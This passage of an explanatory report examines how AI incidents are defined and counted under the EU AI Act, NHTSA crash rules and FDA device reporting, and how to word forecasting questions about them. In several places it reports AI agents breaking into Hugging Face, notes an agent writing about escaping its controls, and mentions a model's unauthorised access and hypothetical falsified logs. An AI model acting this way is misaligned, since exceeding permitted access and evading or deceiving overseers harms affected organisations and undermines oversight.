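- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

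DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticized. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission issued a draft on September 26 and invited comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission had apparently not published one by early December. A resolver who needs help with the definition therefore has only a draft, which has gaps and which no authority has to follow.

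The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a low threshold for serious harm to health. Such harm can include a temporary impairment of a body function or a condition that requires a hospital stay, so a broken wrist would probably count. It can also include serious psychological illness.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption has to be irreversible. The draft's examples include permanently lost patient records and a damaged substation that would take years to replace. A three-day national blackout that left every power station intact would not meet this threshold, though any deaths it caused could still make it a serious incident.

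The Act omits the word "serious" from the category for fundamental rights. Read literally, the category would cover the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant. The Commission's draft narrows it to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. But the draft doesn't give a number for "large scale", and a national authority or a court could prefer the literal reading.

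The draft assesses property damage by whether it makes something unusable for its intended purpose, and suggests that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an AI controller wrecked a €2,000 gas boiler, that damage alone might count as a serious incident.

### "Directly or indirectly"

Under the draft guidance, an AI system's failure caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, and its error counts as a cause of harm to the patient even though a doctor relied on the result and made the wrong diagnosis.

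This standard is easier to meet than the American requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, but it still depends on what would have happened without the AI system. If most radiologists miss the same tumour when they read the scan unaided, the system may have made no difference. The company must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, even if that question is unsettled, so a count of reports will include some harms that AI systems turn out not to have caused.

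The draft also excludes harm from a user's unexpected errors. It covers harm from using the system for its intended purpose and from any misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen. If software was designed for adults and a clinic used it on newborns, lawyers could disagree about whether the company should have foreseen that use.

### From the company to Brussels

Article 73 sets out the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Suppose a Spanish company launches software in January 2028 that ranks emergency calls, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. On March 1, the software gives low priority to a caller in Lyon who is having a heart attack, and the caller dies. The ambulance service works out what happened and tells the company on March 7.

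The company must report the death to a market surveillance authority in France, where the incident occurred, as soon as it suspects that its software was responsible. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadline is ten days after the company becomes aware of the incident, or March 17. It may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the software in a way that could affect the investigation without telling the authorities first. The French authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

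The usual reporting deadline is 15 days. It falls to two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A company could have two days to report a hiring tool that discriminates in five countries and ten days to report a death, so the deadlines are a poor measure of severity for forecasters.

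### Incidents that go to other regulators

Article 73 requires much less reporting where other EU laws already require reports. For AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, companies have to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Software that analyses medical scans is normally a medical device, so the patient's injury from the misread scan in the Commission's example would probably not be reported under Article 73. Reports of the 60 deaths from a faulty drug-dosing system, the opening example of an ambiguous "single incident", would probably go to medical device regulators too.

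The draft applies the same reduction to AI systems that help run electricity, gas, water and road traffic, because operators in those sectors already report major disruptions under EU cybersecurity and resilience laws. It treats banks and other financial firms with reporting duties under the EU's digital resilience law similarly. In one of the draft's examples, companies would still report a system that repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas during shortages. They might not have to file an Article 73 report on a system that accidentally blacked out an entire country. That blackout could still meet the definition of a serious incident, so a question about incidents that "occur" could resolve differently from one about incidents that companies "report".

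Article 73 doesn't cover AI in cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. In July 2026, legislators moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. If an industrial robot crushes a worker after that, the manufacturer's report will probably fall under machinery law.

### What the postponement changed

Legislators made that change in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on July 24, 2026, and entered into force three days later. The regulation mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply on August 2, 2026.

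The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which determine which systems are high-risk, what those systems must be able to do, and what the companies that sell or use them must do. The sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

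Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it, so it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The Omnibus also exempts most systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company whose hiring software discriminates in 2026 therefore almost certainly does not have to report it under Article 73.

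Tests in real-world conditions may be an exception. Article 60 requires companies to report serious incidents during such tests as Article 73 describes, and the Omnibus lets member states allow similar tests of AI in cars and aircraft if companies meet the same reporting requirement. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian during one of these tests, the company might have to file a report, but the AI Act would not require one if the same car hit a pedestrian in ordinary use.

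The exemption for older systems will continue after the postponement ends. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same version to 500 more employers in 2028 without having to report incidents. Because most software changes constantly, the company will have to judge when its updates significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption lasts until August 2, 2030. If the emergency-call software had gone on sale in 2027, its maker might not have had to report the death in Lyon.

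*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. Legislators could decide on a further delay, and a forecaster who expects a count for 2028 has to allow for that.

### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 already requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The office can demand information, evaluate a model, impose a fine or remove a model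 from the market.

More exact deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Under its Commitment 9, a company has the following time to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
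| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. One incident could easily produce five or six documents.

A cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and signing a voluntary code that includes breaches cannot change the law's definition. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The Commission's draft guidance also notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. A company that reports a breach with no other harm may therefore be following the code without a clear duty under the Act.

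Article 55 could also lead to many reports about individual users. If somebody died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, its developer would have to consider whether the model had indirectly led to the death. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to make that decision many times a year, and a new internal policy could affect the number of reports more than any change in the model.

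The Commission has published a template for Article 55 reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report. This should encourage companies to report doubtful cases, so a forecaster cannot treat every report as a confirmed incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under EU rules

Whether the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face counts as a serious incident depends largely on the code. Nobody died, and the argument for serious harm to property is weak because Hugging Face could rebuild its servers. An infringement of fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had taken personal data. But the intrusion fits the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fairly well, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly of attacks on the developer's own systems. OpenAI connected its agents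 with the intrusion on July 20, so its initial report would have been due by July 25.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office. But Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required the report.

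*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. One possible objection is that the attack involved an unreleased research model. Article 2, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release that model. But the code calls for companies to manage a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. An exemption for unreleased models would also leave out the period when developers know least about how a model behaves.

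A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The incident would therefore have been included in a count of incidents known to the AI Office but not in a count of formal reports.

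The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly whether either event was a serious incident. But it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on October 14, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the office had "started enforcing these rules".

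A question that required the AI Office to declare a serious incident could not have resolved as yes on this evidence, because a request for information is not a finding. The Commission's later questions are more useful for forecasting a count. In November, it asked both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission evidently still had no reliable total more than a year after the reporting duty began.

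### One death or more than fifty

Unlike SB 53, the EU definition does not require mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and it does not list things the model must have done. The 60 drug-dosing deaths, which would probably fall outside SB 53, would therefore count under Article 3(49), as would the first death alone.

The EU definition also doesn't require an AI system to act without human oversight. The Binance theft may therefore fit it better than SB 53's definition, because $6.34 billion in stolen cryptocurrency is surely serious harm to property, and the hijacked AI tool would only have to be an indirect cause. The tool was probably not a high-risk system, but if it ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer might have had to report the theft under Article 55 after learning of the model's role.

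A low threshold produces more data, but the total is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. An incident that kills 300 people and one that puts a single person in hospital overnight each add one to the count. Even if the count were limited to fatal incidents, a forecaster could not use it alone to estimate how many were very large. Suppose there were 1,000 fatal incidents. If each tenfold increase in the minimum number of deaths made incidents ten times rarer, about 20 of the 1,000 would have killed 50 people or more. If it made them a hundred times rarer, the expected number would be 0.4. The forecaster would need to know how many people died in each incident to tell these cases apart, and would still have to assume that large disasters have roughly the same causes as small accidents.

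### How many serious incidents in 2028?

The first problem with the forecasting question "How many serious incidents will be reported under the AI Act in 2028?" is that companies will send reports to different places. Most reports about high-risk systems will go to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, however, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the company's home country. Article 55 reports also go to the AI Office, and it is unclear whether they would count.

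One incident can also produce duplicate reports. A company whose system causes harm in six countries may have to report to six authorities, and each may receive an initial report and a complete one. The table lists five invented events for 2028 and omits the notifications that national authorities send to the Commission.

| Event | Documents from the company | Authorities with a record | Separate incidents |
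|---|---|---|---|
| A new hiring tool excludes applicants by ethnicity in six countries, and each authority receives an initial and a complete report | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| An AI company's exam-marking system, built on its own general-purpose model, marks down thousands of disabled pupils | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| An AI safety component fails in a new type of lift in September, killing a passenger, and the company sends two reports | 2 | 1 | 1 |
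| A general-purpose model breaks into a hospital's computers, and its developer sends an initial report, two updates and a final report | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic software misses tumours, and three patients die | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 4 |

The answer could be 19, 10 or 4. Without the Article 55 reports, it could be 15, 9 or 3. None of these totals includes the event with the most deaths, because the software is a medical device. The hospital break-in might also lead to reports under other laws. For example, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents involving digital products since September 11, 2026. A resolver should leave those reports out, even when they describe the same event.

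How national authorities handle reports could also change the total. Without final guidance, one authority might record every document it receives, another might open one file per incident, and a third might discard reports it considers too minor. Uuk reports that the 27 member states were still comparing their experiences of market surveillance at a meeting in November 2026. If a large country changed its filing system in 2028, the European total could jump without any change in how often AI systems cause harm.

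Fundamental-rights cases may be the hardest to predict. The hiring tool in the table counts as one incident, but if it rejected 40,000 people, an authority that read the Act literally could count 40,000 infringements. These cases could also make up much of the total, because they are the only incidents that many companies in medicine, energy and finance will have to report under Article 73. Someone forecasting the total might therefore mostly be forecasting discrimination in recruitment and lending.

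The first total, for 2028, will probably be low because of when the rules take effect. Those for AI in products such as lifts will apply only from August 2, 2028, so they will cover the last five months of the year. Many systems already in use will be exempt, and some companies will still be learning what they have to report, which adds to the usual under-reporting. A much higher total for 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

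Counting serious incidents this way depends on somebody publishing a total, which Article 73 doesn't require any authority to do. The Commission should have the most complete records, since national authorities must notify it of every serious incident. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds that a company has broken the rules for AI systems the Office supervises, or when it makes a company's commitments binding. Those decisions will name the companies but reveal little about the number of incidents. The Commission must also publish an evaluation of the whole Act by August 2029 and could include a count in it, though it doesn't have to.

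A journalist could ask the Commission for the total number of reports. EU residents have a right of access to Commission documents, with exceptions that protect investigations and commercial interests. A total would be less sensitive than the reports themselves, but the right mainly covers existing documents, so the request might fail if the Commission had not already counted the reports.

A better question would name the publication it depends on and leave out Article 55:

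> How many serious incidents did companies report under Articles 73 and 75(1a) of the EU AI Act during 2028, according to the first EU-wide figure the European Commission publishes by December 31, 2029?

Article 75(1a) is the provision that sends some reports about high-risk systems to the AI Office. The criteria could then deal with the remaining problems:

- If the Commission gives separate figures for reports and incidents, the resolver uses the number of incidents. If it gives only one figure, the resolver uses that figure, however the Commission treated duplicates.
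- The figure must cover at least 20 member states.
- The resolver annuls the question if the Commission publishes no such figure in time, or if its only figure includes Article 55 reports.
- The resolver also annuls it if legislators postpone the December 2027 start date again.

The writer should pair this with a yes-or-no question on whether the Commission will publish a suitable figure by the same date. That question would resolve even if the Commission published nothing, and its answer may currently be more useful than the count. If the chance of publication is only 30%, the chance that forecasts of the count will never be scored is at least 70%.

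## Crash and medical device reports: what mandatory counts measure

The laws on AI incidents are too new to show how well companies will comply with them. Two older American systems require companies to report harm, and both publish individual reports, which neither Cal OES nor the European Commission has to do. Carmakers and robotaxi operators have reported crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and medical device makers have reported deaths, injuries and malfunctions under a 1995 rule. In both systems, the number of reports can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm.

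### Which crashes companies must report

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, issued a Standing General Order that requires certain companies to report crashes. The order now names 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It does not require drivers or unlisted companies to report.

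The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the other conditions.

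| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | Same, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

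The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, and the company must report even an unverified allegation.

A crash can be reportable even if the automated system was not at fault. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light and dies, the robotaxi's operator has to report a fatal crash. These broad conditions suit NHTSA, which wants early warning of possible defects and can investigate further. But forecasters can't treat the number of fatal crashes in the data as the number of people killed by automated driving.

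### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets and plans to update them monthly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that, to protect privacy, the agency publishes only the month and year of each crash and withholds part of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

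Those three items are among the most useful for judging what the software did. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that identified three more deadly crashes from redacted federal records. The records list as engaged either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. A resolver could count these crashes without knowing whether the software contributed to any of them.

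Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so the data alone don't give crash rates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Half of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Crashes Are Waymos* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,150 reported crashes, just over half of which involved Waymo vehicles, and calls the figure "concerning". The headline also wrongly classes Waymo's cars as driver assistance systems, when they drive themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Both findings can be true, because a company with the largest fleet can have the most crashes and still have a low crash rate.

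Differences in technology also distort comparisons between companies. WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* reported that Tesla accounted for 273 of 367 driver-assistance crashes when NHTSA first released the data in 2022. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company over a mobile connection, but a carmaker without that technology might never hear of a similar crash unless the owner complained. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

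### How the 2025 amendment broke the series

Wiacek's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged, or about 370 a year. For the next few years, NHTSA expects an average of 5,425 reportable crashes a year with automated driving and 3,704 with driver assistance. NHTSA says the driver-assistance estimate is consistent with the reports it has been receiving.

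A rise from 370 to 5,425 looks alarming, but the second figure is a projection that NHTSA made to estimate paperwork costs. Robotaxi fleets have also grown. The two figures don't even follow the same rules, because an amended order took effect on June 16, 2025. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, compares the old and new versions. Several of the changes affect the count:

- Companies used to report every crash with automated driving. They no longer report one in which another vehicle hit theirs and caused at most $1,000 of damage, unless it meets one of the more serious conditions.
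- A driver-assistance crash that leads only to a tow is no longer reportable.
- If a carmaker and a software developer both know about a crash, usually only one of them now has to report it.

NHTSA also changed how it classifies crashes in its charts, because companies had sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance. It now classifies them by the type of system reported as engaged, and it publishes data from before and after June 16, 2025 separately. A question opened in January 2025 about the number of crashes reported that year would have spanned two sets of rules, with no official way to convert counts between them. A clause annulling the question if the reporting rules changed would have helped.

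The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, unless the agency extends or replaces it. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation and could change the conditions again. It could also repeal the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions public speculation in early 2025 that the order would be eliminated.

### Cruise's incomplete reports and Tesla's late ones

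On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and that November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

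The omission would not have changed a crash count, because Cruise had reported the crash. But a resolver who read only the first reports would have missed the most important thing the robotaxi did. The criteria for questions about what an AI system did should allow later corrections and findings from outside the company.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although the rules then required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch, which can make one month look unusually dangerous if a forecaster counts crashes by the date NHTSA received the reports. Counting by crash date avoids this, but then the totals for past months keep growing as late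 reports arrive.

### Late and missing data on medical devices

Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

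| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 medical device reports were definitely late, including 1,004 of the 13,587 reports of deaths. The summary opens by saying that over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but more than half of those had no usable date and could have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) more accurately describes nearly a third of reports as "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. The study covered only reports that manufacturers eventually filed, so it doesn't estimate how many events they never reported.

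A few companies can dominate the figures. Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to Medical Device Network. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports in the study stemmed from observations during a March 2020 inspection. If an inspection prompts a company to file a backlog of reports, that year's total rises because of events from earlier years.

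Manufacturers also depend on hospitals and patients to tell them about problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so their ratio is not a reliable reporting rate, but they suggest that many events never reach a manufacturer.

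### What the device reports reveal about AI

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports on 823 AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, so a forecaster who predicted next year's total would largely be predicting how many reports two manufacturers file. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table of reports by product type allows at most 82%.

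Their classification of events is no more reliable. The data contain two deaths, both linked to the glucose monitor. In one case, the patient's wife later made clear that the device had nothing to do with the death. In the other, the patient had many other health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved. The question "How many deaths will manufacturers report for AI-enabled devices?" would therefore have resolved to two, although the written accounts describe no death that could be attributed to a device or its AI.

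The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with about 22% of reports on devices in general, and none of the AI reports gave a location. Anyone resolving a question about events in a particular year would have to exclude almost a third of the AI reports or guess their dates.

Some AI failures don't fit the reporting rule. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The system is badly wrong about the group, but no single prediction proves it. A patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy, so nobody would have an individual malfunction to report.

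Devices with serious problems can also have few or no reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of MAUDE and a database of European safety notices for 903 AI-enabled devices. The search found no record in either database for 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, though some records may exist under names it missed. Even so, a forecaster who treated an absence of reports as evidence of safety would have misjudged about half of the recalled devices.

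### Why companies report too little or too much

Roach estimates that a crash report takes about two hours and costs roughly $250 in labour. Failing to file can cost much more, because NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If these were the only costs, companies would report almost everything.

But a report can also lead to an investigation, a recall, bad publicity or a lawsuit. Cruise probably had more to fear from losing its permits than from any fine. A company that fears such consequences may interpret the rules narrowly or leave out damaging details. Publishing the reports makes them more useful to forecasters but gives companies more reason to withhold information.

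Companies can also avoid learning about incidents. NHTSA's order requires a company to report what it hears but not to seek further details. A company that spends money on better monitoring may find and report more crashes, and so appear more dangerous than a competitor that didn't check for them.

The amount of judgement a rule requires also matters. NHTSA designed its definition of a crash to limit "subjective judgment calls", and most of its conditions are easy to check, such as whether an airbag deployed. A device manufacturer, however, has to decide whether its product may have contributed to an injury. AI developers will often face even harder decisions, as with SB 53's deception category.

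NHTSA can also check police records, news stories and drivers' complaints for crashes that companies did not report to it. If a model falsifies its logs inside an AI company, there may be no outside record to check.

Other pressures lead companies to report too much. A cautious lawyer will usually file an unnecessary report rather than risk a penalty for not filing. Babic and colleagues describe a heart test that missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer reported an injury, although it concluded that a human analyst was at fault, not the software. Publicity can also raise the count, especially under NHTSA's order, because a company can receive notice of a crash from a news story. After a widely publicised accident, journalists and customers may look harder for similar ones, so reports could increase even if accidents did not.

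### A count that rises while harm falls

A simple model separates these influences:

> reported count = true events × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed

"True events" means all events that meet the reporting rule. Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. If companies detect half of 1,000 true events, judge 60% of those reportable, and file reports on 90% of the events they judge reportable, the count is 270.

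Suppose a regulator fines a company for failing to report incidents one year after a new reporting system begins. Other companies then improve their monitoring, and their lawyers tell them to report doubtful cases. AI systems also become safer. The invented figures below show what could happen.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share detected | 40% | 70% |
| Share judged reportable | 50% | 60% |
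| Share filed | 80% | 90% |
| Reported count | 160 | 302 |

The count rises by 89% even though the number of harmful events falls by 20%. Newspapers would probably report a surge in AI incidents.

The model leaves out duplicates and reports of events that don't meet the rule, so a forecaster would have to add both. With 50 such reports in the second year, the total would be 352. Changing the rule also changes the number of true events. That number fell immediately when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor collisions, even though cars were no safer than before.

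The forecaster could estimate the true number of events from a count of reports only by knowing what share of events companies reported. In the second year, that share was about 38%. If an outsider knew only that it was between 10% and 40%, 302 reports could represent about 750 to 3,000 events. Neither the crash data nor the device studies narrow that range much, because they describe only the reports that companies filed. The same problem will affect Cal OES's annual summary and any European total for serious incidents.

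### Questions about reports

The title of a question based on such a count should say "reported", and its criteria should specify which release of the data settles it. NHTSA's data could support this one:

> How many crashes from 2027 will appear in NHTSA's public file of automated-driving reports, in the first release with data through March 15, 2028 or later?

Waiting until March allows time for most of December's crashes to appear. A company that learns of a minor crash in early January does not have to report it until February 15. The release should also come out close to the current order's expiry in April. The criteria could add these rules:

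- The resolver uses the latest version of each report and counts reports with the same incident number as one crash. A report without an incident number counts separately.
- Later releases do not change the answer, so the resolver saves a copy of the file.
- The resolver annuls the question if NHTSA changes the reporting conditions for any part of 2027, or if no suitable release is public by July 1, 2028.

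Forecasting questions about these counts are often better with ranges as answer options than with an exact number. With options such as "3,000 to 5,999" and "6,000 to 9,999", a few unmatched duplicate reports would rarely change the answer. The ranges should be wide enough to allow for a new company joining the market or an existing one filing a backlog.

A ratio can remove some of the distortion. Crashes per million miles would account for fleet size, but the question could cover only companies that publish their mileage. The share of reported crashes that are fatal can be calculated from NHTSA's data alone, and it would not change if companies' reporting of fatal and minor crashes improved by the same proportion.

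Reporting of fatal and nonfatal crashes probably won't improve equally, because deaths are already harder to miss. Suppose 1,000 crashes happen each year, of which 50 are fatal, and companies report 45 of the fatal ones. If they report 190 nonfatal crashes one year and 380 the next, the fatal share of reported crashes drops from 19% to 11%, even though the actual numbers of fatal and nonfatal crashes haven't changed. A question about the number of reported fatal crashes would be less sensitive to this change in reporting, but its criteria would still have to state whether a crash counts when a drunk driver hits a robotaxi.

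## Lawsuits, investigations and court findings as evidence of AI harm

Crash and device reports mostly come from the companies whose products are involved. In a court case, an opposing party can question a company's engineers and demand its internal documents before a judge or jury decides what happened. A court's finding should therefore be better evidence of AI harm than a company's report. But findings are rare and take a long time, and most legal steps that make the news happen long before a finding.

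### What each official act establishes

| Act | Who decides | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | A prosecutor or regulator | An official thinks the matter is worth pursuing |
| Subpoena | Usually the same official | The official is demanding documents or testimony |
| Complaint filed | The plaintiff | Someone has made specific accusations in court |
| Settlement without admission | Both sides | Both sides prefer a deal to a trial |
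| Consent order | Both sides, with a judge's or agency's approval | The company has accepted enforceable duties, usually without a ruling on the facts |
| Verdict | A jury | The plaintiff did or did not prove a particular claim |
| Judgment after appeal | Appeal judges | The trial had no legal error serious enough to change the result |

An AI company can face a criminal investigation and a civil suit at the same time. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after authorities said that ChatGPT had been used in a mass shooting at Florida State University. The investigation was still going on when the state filed a separate civil suit over chatbot safety on June 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

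The amount of proof required rises from investigation to criminal conviction. An attorney general needs very little evidence to open an investigation, and a subpoena generally only has to seek relevant information. To win a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

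Under the civil standard, a plaintiff can win even when the claim as a whole is less than 50% likely to be true. Suppose a jury sees a 70% chance that a product was defective and, independently, a 70% chance that such a defect would have caused the victim's death. The family wins because each part passes 50%, even though the chance that both are true is only 49%. A verdict for the company shows only that the plaintiff's evidence fell short.

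### How the states responded to the Hugging Face intrusion

The first official response came about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on August 3 that 15 state attorneys general had written to the company. They wanted it to keep records that included an agent's notes to itself on escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

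The letter also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report misconduct and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the coalition believes OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal laws, which is only a suspicion. The announcement is also unreliable on the facts, since it says OpenAI released an experimental model in July, when the company was testing that model internally.

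Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The full title of the state's announcement includes the phrase "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach" (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A resolver should not use a prosecutor's headline to judge the scale of an incident. Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

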